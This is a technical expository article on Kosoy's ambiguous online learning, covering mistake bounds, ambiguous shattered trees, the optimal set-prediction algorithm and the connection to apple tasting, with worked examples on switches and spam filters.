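Seven is also the most that eight hypotheses can yield, since AL is at most |H| − 1 for every finite class. The intersection learner already implies this bound, but Kosoy also proves it from the trees, which shows what limits the rank. She first removes useless nodes. If the special edge at a node is not relevant to any leaf, the adversary gains nothing by taking it and could start from the node below, so removing the upper node and its other branches does not lower the rank.

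After this clean-up, the special edge at every remaining node is relevant to at least one leaf below it, and the hypothesis at that leaf forbids the label of some other edge at the node. We can walk down the tree from the root by taking that other edge at each node. Every hypothesis below that edge must allow its label, so the one that forbids it cannot appear there. Each step therefore rules out a new hypothesis. Every path in a tree of rank r has at least r edges, so the walk rules out at least r hypotheses and ends at a leaf with another one, which means the class contains at least r + 1 hypotheses.

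The same walk gives a bound when there are finitely many instances. Suppose it reaches an instance x that it has already visited. The hypothesis that forbids the next label sits at a leaf below the current node, so it must allow every label the adversary has announced for x so far. The forbidden label is therefore new for x. Since this happens on every visit, the walk can visit x at most |Y| times, so its length, and therefore AL, is at most |X|·|Y|. The classical bound is |X|, because the classical adversary gets only one useful round from each instance.

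A large class need not have a large AL. Kosoy reverses the roles of the two sets in the switches example, so that every switch always lights the lamp except a single faulty one, which may or may not light it. Here h_k(x) is {0, 1} for x = k and {1} for all other switches. The learner predicts {1} until the lamp stays dark. That is its only mistake, because the dark lamp identifies the faulty switch and so rules out every hypothesis except one. In the original example, a dark lamp rules out only one hypothesis. AL is 1 for two or more switches, and the same learner works on an endless row.

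### Learning from whole sets

For a multivalued class, the Littlestone dimension L treats each set h(x) as a single label. It measures how hard the class would be to learn if the adversary revealed the entire set of allowed labels after each round and the learner had to predict that set exactly. On the endless row with one reliable switch, L is 1. The learner predicts {0, 1} for every switch until the reliable one appears. It makes its only mistake there, because the revealed set {1} identifies the reliable switch.

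L is at most AL for every class, so by this comparison, seeing only one allowed label can make the problem harder but never easier. To prove it, Kosoy converts each Littlestone tree into an ambiguous one with the same nodes. Take a node whose two edges carry the sets A and B. Since the sets differ, one of them, say A, contains a label y that B lacks. She puts y on the edge that carried A and any member of B on the other edge, which becomes the special one. The edge with y is relevant to every leaf below it because it is not special. The special edge is relevant to every leaf below it because the hypotheses there give the instance the set B, which doesn't contain y. With all edges relevant, a Littlestone tree of depth d becomes an ambiguous tree of rank d.

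In such a tree, the learner makes a mistake in every round. If L is infinite, such trees exist at every depth, so the adversary can force N mistakes in N rounds for any N. The sorting machine with the inspector is an example if the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 8. The adversary again sends parcels from the middle of the remaining range of cut-offs. If the learner rules out an acceptance, the adversary lets the parcel through and keeps the lower half of the range. If the learner allows an acceptance, the adversary rejects the parcel and keeps the upper half, where an acceptance would be impossible. Each prediction is wrong under every remaining cut-off, and the adversary can always halve the range again.

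### Why an infinite AL forces √N mistakes

When L is finite but AL is infinite, the adversary can use trees of any finite rank. But a high rank alone does not guarantee many mistakes in a game of limited length, because most edges on a path might be irrelevant. A tree of rank 20 might need paths with a million edges. If depth grew that fast with rank, the adversary could force only about log N mistakes in N rounds.

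Kosoy rules this out by showing how to trim any tree that is too deep. For every whole number m, a tree of rank at least m² contains a smaller tree of rank at least m whose paths have at most m² edges. If AL is infinite, the adversary can set m = ⌊√N⌋ (the square root of N, rounded down), trim a tree of rank at least m² to fit into N rounds, and force at least ⌊√N⌋ mistakes.

The proof is by induction on m. For m = 0, a single leaf is enough. As an example of the inductive step, suppose the claim holds for m = 9 and take a tree of rank at least 100. This tree should contain a tree of rank 10 whose paths have at most 100 edges.

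We walk down from the root along the special edges and stop as soon as some leaf below, which we call u, has ten relevant edges among those already walked. This must happen, because walking all the way to the bottom would lead to a leaf with at least 100 relevant edges, all of them on the walk. We keep the ten nodes where those ten relevant edges start and remove the other nodes on the walk, along with their side branches. The last of the ten special edges now leads straight to u, so u has exactly ten relevant edges on a path of length ten.

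The ten nodes still have side branches, which begin with edges that are not special. The adversary enters a side branch when the learner has left out its label. Any leaf in such a branch had at least 100 relevant edges in the original tree. At most nine of them lay on the walk above the branch, since otherwise the walk would have stopped earlier, and one was the edge leading into the branch. So at least 90 lie inside the branch, which is more than 81. By the case m = 9, the branch therefore contains a tree of rank at least 9 whose paths have at most 81 edges. If we replace the branch with this smaller tree, each leaf has at least nine relevant edges inside it, and the edge leading into it is a tenth.

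Every leaf of the new tree has at least ten relevant edges. No path has more than 91 edges, because it has up to ten from the root into a side branch and up to 81 within that branch. The same step leads from any m to m + 1, since (m + 1)² − (m + 1) ≥ m², as needed for the rank, and m² + m + 1 ≤ (m + 1)², as needed for the path length.

Both inequalities are loose, as you can see from the numbers 90 and 91. The same proof works with m(m + 1)/2 in place of m². For m = 9 and m = 10 this gives 45 and 55, and both inequalities become equalities, since 55 − 10 = 45 and 45 + 10 = 55. Kosoy doesn't state this sharper version, which forces about √(2N) mistakes. In 10,000 rounds, the adversary can then force 140 mistakes rather than 100.

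### The square root on the endless row of switches

On a particular class, the adversary may force more mistakes than these general guarantees. The endless row with one reliable switch is simple enough to work out exactly. The illustrative calculation below does not come from Kosoy's paper.

The benchmark is a patient learner, which starts to predict {1} for a switch only after the switch has worked m times without failing. With a well-chosen m, its bound of m + N/(m + 1) mistakes is below 2√N, which is 200 for N = 10,000. The square root arises because raising m allows more underconfidence mistakes but makes it harder for the adversary to force overconfidence mistakes.

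The general lower bound guarantees the adversary only 100 mistakes here, which leaves a gap of almost a factor of two. The tree used for the finite rows forces 140, but it is still limited because it works on one switch at a time. Whenever the lamp stays dark, all the underconfidence mistakes the adversary built up on that switch stop counting.

An adversary can avoid this loss by keeping a second switch in reserve. Let the score of a switch be the number of times it has lit the lamp while the learner predicted {0, 1}. The adversary always has two switches that have never failed, a leader and a challenger, and the leader's score is at least as high as the challenger's. The adversary presses only the challenger. If the learner predicts {0, 1}, the lamp lights and the challenger's score rises by one. If this puts the challenger ahead, the two switches swap roles. If the learner predicts {1},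 the lamp stays dark, and a new switch with a score of zero replaces the challenger. At the end, the adversary declares the leader to be the reliable switch.

Let a be the leader's final score and b the number of times the lamp stayed dark. The learner has then made a + b mistakes. How many rounds can have passed? Every round in which the lamp lit added one to the combined score of the two switches. Every dark round removed the challenger's score, which was never more than a. The combined score at the end is at most 2a, so the lamp lit at most 2a + ab times. Adding the dark rounds gives

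N ≤ 2a + ab + b = (a + 1)(b + 2) − 2.

If a + b were 197 or less, the factors a + 1 and b + 2 would add up to at most 200. Their product would then be at most 100 · 100 = 10,000, and N at most 9,998. In 10,000 rounds the adversary can therefore force at least 198 mistakes. (A prediction that leaves out the label 1 gives the adversary a mistake without costing it a switch, so the learner cannot escape that way.)

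A learner with a patience of 99 makes at most 198 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. It can make at most 99 underconfidence mistakes, and each overconfidence mistake takes 100 rounds. If it makes all 99 underconfidence mistakes, the other 9,901 rounds allow 99 overconfidence mistakes, for a total of 198. It can make a 100th overconfidence mistake only if it makes no underconfidence mistakes, for a total of 100. The maximum of 198 matches the lower bound, so AL(H, 10,000) is exactly 198 for this class. For general N, the inequality above gives at least 2√(N + 2) − 3 mistakes, which is within three of the patient learner's 2√N.

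### Three growth rates

Since L is never larger than AL, a class can have both finite, only AL infinite, or both infinite. The published abstract of Kosoy's paper gives the mistake bound for each case, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is O(1), meaning at most a constant, when both are finite, Θ̃(√N) when only AL is infinite, and Θ(N) when both are infinite. Θ means that the stated rate is both an upper and a lower bound, and the tilde means that factors that are powers of log N are ignored.

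The trees give the lower bounds for the second and third cases. The upper bound in the third case is trivial, since a learner can't make more than N mistakes in N rounds. Proving the upper bound in the second case requires a learner that makes only about √N mistakes on every class with finite L, including classes for which a simple patience rule is not available. Kosoy constructs one using a form of weighted voting.

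| AL | L | Growth | Example | Best mistake bound for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Constant | Endless row with one faulty switch | 1 |
| Infinite | Finite | About √N | Endless row with one reliable switch | 198 |
| Infinite | Infinite | N | Sorting machine with an inspector and a real-valued cut-off | 10,000 |

As the number of rounds N grows, a class's mistake bound either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, in which case the adversary can force a mistake in every round. No class has a bound that grows like N^(1/4) or N^(2/3). Classical online learning has only the constant and linear rates. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, had already found all three rates in a two-label game in which the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1.

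Growth rates describe behavior as N increases without limit, and they can be misleading for a large finite class. A row of a million switches with one reliable switch has an AL of 999,999, so its mistake bound counts as constant in the table. In 10,000 rounds, however, the adversary can press at most 10,000 switches, so the best mistake bound is 198, the same as for the endless row. The bound keeps growing like √N as long as the adversary has unpressed switches left, and the constant would matter only in games of hundreds of billions of rounds.

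## Computing the prediction with the fewest worst-case mistakes

The adversary can use a tree to force mistakes. To limit them, the learner can use Kosoy's Ambiguous Optimal Algorithm, which extends Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm to predictions that are sets and achieves the bound AL(H, N).

### Why each hypothesis needs its own count

The Standard Optimal Algorithm can ignore its past mistakes. In the classical game, the learner makes a mistake when its prediction differs from the revealed label, so the number of past mistakes is the same under every surviving hypothesis, and only future mistakes depend on which one is true.

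When each hypothesis allows a set of labels, the hypotheses still consistent with the data can also imply different numbers of past mistakes. For instance, suppose the inspector's cut-off is either 4 or 6 kilograms, and the learner predicted {accepted, rejected} for three 5-kilogram parcels that were all rejected. Those predictions count as three mistakes if the cut-off is 6 and none if it is 4.

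A final 5-kilogram parcel arrives. In a fresh game, {rejected} and {accepted, rejected} would be equally good, since each risks one mistake. After the three earlier parcels, however, {accepted, rejected} risks a total of four mistakes, because the cut-off may be 6. With {rejected}, the total cannot exceed three. If the parcel is accepted, {rejected} was an overconfidence mistake, but the cut-off must then be 4, and this is the learner's only mistake.

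A learner that remembers only which hypotheses survive cannot tell these two situations apart. The Ambiguous Optimal Algorithm therefore also tracks w(h), the number of mistakes the algorithm has made so far if h is true, for every surviving hypothesis h. After predicting the label set α for the instance x and seeing the label y, it removes every hypothesis h whose set of allowed labels, h(x), does not contain y. For each remaining h, it then adds 1 to w(h) if y is missing from α or if α contains a label outside h(x).

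An overconfidence mistake raises every remaining count by one, so it leaves the differences between them unchanged. An underconfidence mistake raises only the counts of hypotheses that rule out part of the prediction. (Some learners that give a single answer instead of a set need similar counts.)

### The weighted dimension

To choose a prediction, the algorithm needs to know how many mistakes the adversary can still force, given the counts so far. Kosoy's measure of this adds the counts to the ranks of ambiguous shattered trees. The weighted rank of a tree is

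rank_w(T) = the minimum, over all leaves u, of (number of edges relevant to u) + w(h_u),

where h_u is the hypothesis at the leaf u. The weighted dimension AL_w(H, n) is the largest weighted rank of any tree for H whose paths have at most n edges. Here H contains only the surviving hypotheses, and n is the number of rounds left. The weighted dimension is the total number of mistakes, past and future, that the adversary can guarantee by the end of the game.

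At the start, all counts are zero, so the weighted dimension equals AL(H, N). With no rounds left, every tree is a single leaf, and the adversary picks the surviving hypothesis with the highest count.

The 2025 preprint of *Ambiguous Online Learning* has a maximum over the leaves in this definition, but it must be a minimum, as in the unweighted rank, because the learner's predictions help decide which leaf the adversary reaches. For example, with the three switches, consider a tree that consists of a hundred presses of switch 0. At each node, the special edge "lit" leads to the next press and the edge "dark" leads to a leaf with h_1. The leaf at the bottom has h_0 and a hundred relevant edges, so the maximum is 100. But if the learner predicts {1} at the first press and the lamp stays dark, it ends up at a leaf with only one relevant edge. The tree therefore guarantees only the minimum,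 which is 1.

### Choosing a prediction

When an instance x arrives and n rounds remain after the current one, the algorithm tries out every set α of labels as a prediction. For each α, it considers every label y that some surviving hypothesis allows. It works out which hypotheses would survive y, updates their counts as if it had predicted α, and computes the weighted dimension for the remaining n rounds. The largest result over all y is the worst case for α. The algorithm predicts the set with the smallest worst case:

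α* = the set α that minimizes max over y of AL_{w(α,y)}(H_y, n),

where H_y contains the surviving hypotheses that allow y and w(α,y) stands for their updated counts.

The game with three switches is small enough to work through by hand. This illustration does not come from Kosoy's paper. As before, the hypothesis h_k allows only the label 1, "lit", at switch k and both labels at the other two. Suppose the game lasts four rounds. The adversary can force two mistakes, so the algorithm has to avoid a third.

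In round 1, the adversary presses switch 0. The predictions {1} and {0, 1} both have a worst case of two mistakes. The predictions {0} and the empty set have a worst case of three, because if the lamp lights, it adds a mistake to every hypothesis's count, and the adversary still has three rounds to force two more. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by predicting {0, 1} and the lamp lights. The count of h_0 rises to 1 because the prediction includes the label 0, which h_0 rules out at this switch.

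In round 2, the adversary presses switch 1, and two rounds will remain afterwards. A dark lamp would eliminate h_1. The four possible predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Counts of h_0, h_1, h_2 if lit | Weighted dimension if lit | Counts of h_0, h_2 if dark | Weighted dimension if dark | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {0, 1} | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
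| {0} | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Empty set | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |

In round 2 the algorithm predicts {0, 1}, its only option with a worst case of two mistakes. Predicting {1} could lead to three. If the lamp stays dark after that prediction, h_0 has a count of 2 and h_2 a count of 1, and the adversary can press switch 2 next. If the learner predicts {1} again, the lamp stays dark and the count of h_0 reaches 3. If the learner predicts {0, 1} instead, the lamp lights and the count of h_2 also reaches 2. The adversary can then use the last round to raise one of the two counts to 3, whatever the learner predicts.

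Suppose the lamp lights and the adversary returns to switch 0 in round 3. The sets {1} and {0, 1} are tied again, and this time the algorithm picks {1}. The lamp stays dark, which eliminates h_0 and adds 1 to the other two counts. In round 4, the adversary presses switch 2. Predicting {1} could now raise the count of h_1 to 3, so the algorithm predicts {0, 1}. Here is the whole game:

| Round | Switch | Prediction | Lamp | w(h_0) | w(h_1) | w(h_2) | Weighted dimension |
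|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | {0, 1} | Lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | {0, 1} | Lit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | {1} | Dark | Eliminated | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | {0, 1} | Lit | Eliminated | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The learner made two mistakes whichever of the two surviving hypotheses is true. They were in rounds 2 and 3 if h_1 is true, and in rounds 3 and 4 if h_2 is true.

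The weighted dimension stays at 2 because this adversary always chooses the outcome that allows the most mistakes over the whole game. If the lamp had stayed dark in round 1, the weighted dimension would have dropped to 1, and the algorithm would have made at most one mistake in the whole game.

### Ties and the length of the game

The best first prediction depends on how long the game lasts. For the three switches, the calculation gives the following results:

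| Number of rounds | Best first predictions | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {0, 1} | 1 |
| 3 | All four sets | 2 |
| 4 | {1} and {0, 1} | 2 |
| 5 or more | {1} | 2 |

In a two-round game, the cautious first prediction {0, 1} is best because the adversary has too few rounds to exploit it. With five rounds, the adversary can light the lamp at one switch after another and build up counts for several hypotheses at once. It can then force a third mistake if the learner starts with {0, 1}.

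The tie in the three-round game includes the empty set, even though the empty set is certain to be wrong. Kosoy's pseudocode checks the candidate sets one by one and changes its choice only when it finds a strictly smaller worst case, so it predicts the empty set if it checks that set first. The guarantee of at most two mistakes still holds, but the learner makes a mistake in that round that a different prediction might have avoided.

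The learner can avoid such choices by replacing each candidate α with the intersection of all the sets h(x) that contain it, where h runs over the surviving hypotheses, or with the full label set Y if no h(x) contains it. The new set contains α, so it is never overconfident where α was not. It is also contained in every h(x) that contains α, so it is never underconfident where α was correct. No count can therefore be higher than it would be with α. At switch 0, the empty set becomes {1} and {0} becomes {0, 1}.

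### Why the total cannot grow

Kosoy proves the mistake bound by showing that the weighted dimension never rises while the learner follows the algorithm. Suppose the smallest worst-case total in some round is r. Then for every predicted set α, there is a label after which some tree for the surviving hypotheses has weighted rank at least r. Kosoy joins some of these trees under a new root to form a single tree for the start of the round. If this tree's weighted rank under the old counts is also at least r, then the weighted dimension was already at least r before the round.

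The hard part is choosing which trees to join. Kosoy defines B as the set of every label that is the bad label of some prediction that excludes it. The learner could have predicted B itself, so B also has a bad label. That label must be in B, because otherwise it would be the bad label of a prediction that excludes it, and would therefore be in B.

The new root carries the current instance and has one edge for each label in B. The special edge, which has B's bad label, leads to the tree for the prediction B. Every other edge leads to the tree for a prediction that omits that edge's label.

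It remains to check that the total at each leaf is the same as before. The trees below the root were built with the updated counts, which include any mistake in the current round. Under the old counts that mistake disappears, and an additional relevant edge has to make up for it:

- Below an edge that is not special, the learner had left out the label, so every leaf's hypothesis had gained one mistake. The edge is relevant to every leaf below it, because it is not special.
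- Below the special edge, the learner had predicted B, which contains the revealed label. A leaf's hypothesis had gained a mistake only if it forbids some label in B. These are exactly the labels on the root's edges, so the special edge is relevant to the same leaves.

Every leaf therefore still has a total of at least r. The new tree is only one level deeper than the trees below it, and one more round remains before this round than after it, so the tree fits within the remaining rounds.

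In round 2 of the example, r is 2. A dark lamp is bad for {1}, which leaves out 0, and a lit lamp is bad for {0}, which leaves out 1. So B is {0, 1}, and we can take "lit" as its bad label. The new tree starts with a press of switch 1. Its special edge, "lit", leads to the tree for the prediction {0, 1}, and its "dark" edge leads to the tree for {1}.

Applying this argument to every round gives the mistake bound. The weighted dimension starts at AL(H, N) and never rises. At the end it equals the highest count among the surviving hypotheses, which include the true one. The learner has therefore made at most AL(H, N) mistakes.

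This settles the question only for deterministic learners. For the classical game, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2023) also gives the exact answer for randomized learners. The best expected number of mistakes is half the largest average depth of any mistake tree, where average depth is the expected length of a random walk that takes either edge with equal probability at each branch. An adversary that follows such a walk makes any learner err half the time. The paper also weights the hypotheses, but Kosoy notes that its weights measure how far a hypothesis departs from the data, whereas hers count the learner's mistakes. For ambiguous learning, her upper and lower bounds for randomized learners match only up to a factor that depends on the sets in the class.

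### The cost of the computation

The algorithm must know N in advance because its predictions depend on the exact number of rounds left. If AL is finite, the limit on tree length can be dropped, and the same proof shows that the learner makes at most AL mistakes, however long the game lasts. This version may do worse in a short game. With three switches, it would first predict {1}, which allows two mistakes in two rounds, while {0, 1} allows only one. If AL is infinite, the learner can start by assuming that the game lasts one round, then restart with double the length each time the rounds run out. For a class whose bound grows like √N, these restarts increase the bound by less than a factor of four.

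A more serious obstacle is the number of candidate predictions, because |Y| labels give 2^|Y| sets to try in every round. Two labels give four sets, but the 128 ASCII characters in a text file give about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying only intersections of the sets h(x) can greatly reduce this number if the hypotheses use few different sets, but not if they use almost all 2^|Y|.

The algorithm also has to compute a weighted dimension for each candidate set and each possible next label. If there are finitely many instances and hypotheses, it can do so by working backwards from the end of the game. But each hypothesis may be eliminated or have any count from 0 to N, so there can be up to (N + 2)^|H| situations. For the sorting machine with eight cut-offs and 28 rounds, that is about 656 billion, though many of them can never arise. For an infinite class, the definition of the weighted dimension doesn't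 provide a way to compute it.

Kosoy's pseudocode replays the game from the beginning in every round to reconstruct the counts, so over 100 rounds it computes 5,050 predictions instead of 100. Storing the counts would avoid this repetition, but each prediction would still require the full search.

The algorithm is therefore mainly useful for proving that a learner can achieve the bound AL(H, N). A method that needs less computation sometimes does equally well. The intersection learner is also optimal in a long game with eight cut-offs and an inspector, and the patient learner is optimal in 10,000 rounds on the endless row of switches. Neither learner has to compare candidate sets or compute a dimension.

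## Apple tasting and the limits of the bounds

Apple tasting is an online learning game with the labels 0 and 1 in which the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. For example, suppose a mail filter labels legitimate messages 1 and spam 0, so it delivers a message when it predicts 1 and bins it when it predicts 0. The user reads each delivered message and reports whether it was spam, but nobody checks the binned messages, so the filter gets no feedback on them.

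Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) defined the game in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. It is named after a person sorting apples who can only find out whether one is rotten by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the sorter never finds out about the second kind. Raman and colleagues give a more serious example in *Apple Tasting*. If a prisoner stays in custody because a program predicted that she would reoffend, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

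Unnoticed mistakes also occur in ambiguous online learning, and Kosoy shows that apple tasting is essentially a special case of it. Results about apple tasting therefore help us judge how good her bounds are.

### How often to check

A filter has to deliver some messages that it classifies as spam, because otherwise it might bin legitimate mail forever. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long worked out how often it should do this. They start from a deterministic learner for the classical game, in which the true label always appears. Suppose this learner delivers spam at most M₊ times and bins legitimate mail at most M₋ times. The new filter delivers every message that the classical learner would deliver, and each of the others with probability √(M₋/N). It passes on to the classical learner only the messages whose labels are revealed.

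These random checks deliver at most √(M₋N) spam messages on average. They also limit how much legitimate mail the filter loses. On average, fewer than √(N/M₋) legitimate messages end up in the bin before a check catches one, and after M₋ such catches the classical learner no longer makes this kind of mistake. That adds at most another √(M₋N), so the expected total is at most

M₊ + 2√(M₋N).

For example, suppose there are infinitely many senders and only one is legitimate. In the classical game, a learner can discard everything until its first mistake, so M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the filter delivers 1% of the mail it judges to be spam and makes at most 200 mistakes on average. If instead only one sender is a spammer, the problem is much easier, because the filter can deliver everything until the first spam message arrives, which is its only mistake.

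### Counting the expensive labels

The Littlestone dimension L is 1 in both examples, so a difference in L can't be the reason one is so much harder. Raman and colleagues explain the gap with lopsided mistake trees, which they call apple trees. In an apple tree of width w, a path ends as soon as it contains w edges labelled 1, and every other path continues to the full depth of the tree. The effective width W of a class is the smallest w for which the depth of these trees is bounded.

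With one legitimate sender, a tree of width 1 can have any depth. Each node presents a new sender, the label 1 ends the path, and the label 0 leads to the next node. A tree of width 2 would have to continue after the first 1, but only one hypothesis fits that label, so no such tree is deeper than 1 and W is 2. For a finite class W is always 1, because a tree of width 1 and depth d needs d + 1 different hypotheses.

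The best expected number of mistakes is constant if the effective width W is 1, grows as √N if W is finite but larger than 1, and grows as N if W is infinite, which happens exactly when L is infinite. In the classical game, a learner can limit itself to W − 1 mistakes on legitimate mail. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method then gives an upper bound of 2√((W − 1)N) plus a constant that depends on the class. If W is 1, the filter needs no random checks. It can deliver every message that at least one surviving hypothesis labels legitimate, so it never bins legitimate mail and gets feedback on every mistake.

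Raman and colleagues prove that √N is unavoidable for larger W by having the adversary send the same message many times in a row. If the learner would deliver at least one copy with probability ½ or more, the adversary makes the message spam, and the learner makes at least half a mistake on average. Otherwise the adversary makes the message legitimate, and the learner blocks every copy with probability at least ½. Longer runs lead to more mistakes when the learner blocks a legitimate message, but they leave room for fewer different messages, so the adversary picks a run length that balances the two.

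### Learning without random choices

An adversary who knows a deterministic filter can predict which messages it will check. Raman and colleagues therefore asked whether deterministic learners can limit their mistakes to a vanishing share of the rounds whenever W is finite. They proved that they can for classes with W = 1 or L = 1, and conjectured the same for all other classes with finite W.

Chase and Mehalel (2025) confirmed the conjecture in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Their deterministic learner makes at most a constant times √(L·N·log N) mistakes on every class with finite L, and for some classes no deterministic learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Raman and colleagues' bound for randomized learners has no logarithmic factor and is at most 3√(L·N) for every class with L of at least 1. Randomness can therefore reduce the number of mistakes by a factor that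 grows slowly with N.

The order of the instances also matters. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which instance to label next. For realizable data they find four possible growth rates. The new one lies between constant and √N, with the number of mistakes growing without limit but no faster than log N. If parcels must meet a real-valued weight cut-off, for instance, an adversary that picks the order can force a mistake in every round. A learner that picks the order can accept parcels from heaviest to lightest until it learns that one was too light, then reject the rest, making at most one mistake.

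### Translating apple tasting into sets of labels

To translate an apple-tasting hypothesis h into a multivalued one, Kosoy always allows the label 1 and allows the label 0 only where h says 0:

h′(x) = {h(x)} ∪ {1}.

A legitimate message therefore has the allowed set {1}, and a spam message has the allowed set {0, 1}. Delivering a message corresponds to the prediction {1}, and binning it to the prediction {0, 1}. If the filter bins the message and gets no feedback, we record the label 1, which every translated hypothesis allows, so it rules none of them out.

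Suppose a legitimate message arrives and the filter bins it. In apple tasting, the filter has made a mistake and hears nothing. In the ambiguous game, the learner predicts {0, 1}, sees the label 1, and has made an underconfidence mistake, because the true set is {1}. It doesn't notice this mistake either. The other cases also match:

| Message | Filter's choice | Set predicted | True set | Label recorded | Result in both games |
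|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Deliver | {1} | {1} | 1 | Correct |
| Spam | Deliver | {1} | {0, 1} | 0 | Mistake (overconfidence) |
| Legitimate | Bin | {0, 1} | {1} | 1 | Mistake (underconfidence) |
| Spam | Bin | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | 1 | Correct |

The class with one legitimate sender becomes the endless row with one reliable switch, and the class with one spammer becomes the row with one faulty switch.

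Kosoy proves that an apple-tasting class and its translation have the same best deterministic mistake bound for any number of rounds. One half of the proof turns any ambiguous learner into a filter that delivers a message exactly when the predicted set leaves out 0. The table shows that the filter makes the same mistakes as the ambiguous learner would on the recorded labels. The true hypothesis always allows those labels, so the ambiguous learner's mistake bound applies to the filter.

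For the other half, Kosoy removes the useless nodes from an ambiguous shattered tree and lets the adversary use the tree against a filter. Each remaining node has an edge labelled 0 and a special edge labelled 1. The adversary takes the 0 edge if the filter delivers the message and the 1 edge if the filter bins it. As in the ambiguous game, the learner makes a mistake at every relevant edge on the path, so the adversary can force at least as many mistakes as the tree's rank, which makes the two bounds equal.

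### Why a filter can fail as an ambiguous learner

A good filter is not necessarily a good ambiguous learner, even though the bounds are equal. The label 1 confirms that a message the filter delivered was legitimate, but when an ambiguous learner predicts {1} and receives the label 1, the true set may still be {0, 1}.

Suppose only one sender is legitimate, and a filter delivers a message from sender 7 that turns out to be legitimate. The filter can then safely discard everyone else's mail. The same strategy can fail on the row of switches. If the filter predicts {1} for switch 7 and the lamp lights, it treats switch 7 as the reliable one. But switch 7 may have worked by chance while switch 3 is the reliable one. If the adversary then presses only switch 3, the filter predicts {0, 1} and makes a mistake in every remaining round.

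Kosoy writes that there is no simple way to convert a filter into an ambiguous learner with the same mistake bound. For deterministic filters, however, a small change is enough. Whenever the filter predicts {1} and the label is 1, we restore its memory to what it was before that round. These rounds are never mistakes, since {1} is a correct prediction whether the true set is {1} or {0, 1}. If the filter bins the message, we give it no feedback, even if the label 0 appears. The rounds left in its memory form a game of apple tasting with at most N rounds, which includes every mistake, so the filter's original bound still holds.

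### How tight the bounds are

The translation also partly answers an open question of Kosoy's. Her general upper bound for classes with finite L contains a factor of √log N that her general lower bound lacks, and she asks whether this gap can be closed. Because the translation preserves the best deterministic bound, the classes on which Chase and Mehalel's bound is tight become ambiguous classes whose best bound contains the same logarithmic factor. So no constant multiple of √(L·N) is an upper bound for all ambiguous classes. The general lower bound cannot be raised by a logarithmic factor either, because the patient learner makes fewer than 2√N mistakes on the endless row of switches.

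For finite classes, Kosoy uses a lower bound from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's journal article of 2000. For any k ≥ 2 and N ≥ 1, there is an apple-tasting class of k hypotheses on which every deterministic learner can be forced to make at least

min( N/2, (k − 1)/(2√2), ⅛ · √( N · ln k / ln(1 + N/ln k) ) )

mistakes. By the translation, the same holds for ambiguous learning with two labels. For a fixed number of labels, Kosoy's upper bound for finite classes is at most a constant times √(N · log|H|), and she concludes that it is tight up to a factor of order √log N.

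Growth rates leave out constants, however, and the theorem can guarantee the adversary very little in a game of moderate length. For 1,000 rounds and 1,024 hypotheses, the three terms are 500, about 362 and about 4.7, so the theorem's lower bound is only five mistakes.

A specific class gives a much better lower bound. On a row of 1,024 switches with one reliable switch, the adversary who keeps a second switch in reserve can force 61 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. A patient learner that waits for 31 successes makes at most 61. The hardest class of 1,024 translated hypotheses therefore forces at least 61 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

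### The cost of more labels

Apple tasting has only two labels, so it cannot show how the number of mistakes depends on the size of the label set. With l labels, Kosoy's upper bound for finite classes is at most a constant times l·√(N · log|H|). To test whether the factor l is necessary, she constructs a class with l + 1 labels, 0 to l.

In each round, the adversary picks the l surviving hypotheses under which the learner has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each of them forbids a different label from 1 to l, and all other hypotheses allow every label. If the learner predicts the full set, the adversary announces 0. This eliminates nothing, but it adds an underconfidence mistake under all l chosen hypotheses. If the learner leaves out some label, the adversary announces that label. The learner has then made an overconfidence mistake under every surviving hypothesis, and at most one hypothesis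 is eliminated. (Once fewer than l hypotheses survive, the adversary uses all of them.)

On a row of switches, each press adds an underconfidence mistake under only one hypothesis. Here a single round can add one under l hypotheses, so the adversary needs far fewer rounds. With k ≥ 2l hypotheses, it can force at least (k − 1)/2 mistakes within ⌈k²/l⌉ rounds. For l = 100 and k = 1,000, this guarantees 500 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 for l = 1 and k = 100.

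Multiplying l by 100 thus multiplies the guaranteed number of mistakes by 10, but multiplies the general upper bound by 100. The best general bound must grow at least as fast as √l, but Kosoy leaves open where it lies between √l and l. For a program that learns the syntax of a file with 128 possible characters, √l is about 11, so the answer could change the guarantee by a factor of about 11. Kosoy also proves a more precise bound, in which l gives way to the number of labels needed to identify an allowed set among those that the hypotheses use. The question therefore matters less when a few labels are enough for that.

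## Giving one acceptable answer instead of a set

Some tasks with several correct answers call for only one of them. A program that completes code has to write one valid next character, whereas a compression program benefits from knowing all the characters that could follow. Kosoy's game changes accordingly. In each round the learner names a single label ŷ, and its answer is correct if

ŷ ∈ h*(x),

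where h* is again the true hypothesis. The adversary then reveals some label y from h*(x), as before, and does not say whether ŷ was correct. If ŷ = y, the learner knows that it was right. If the two labels differ, ŷ may be another allowed label or a forbidden one.

Giving one acceptable answer is never harder than predicting a set, and it can be far easier. On the endless row with one reliable switch, a learner that always answers 1 makes no mistakes, while a learner that predicts sets can be forced to make 198 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

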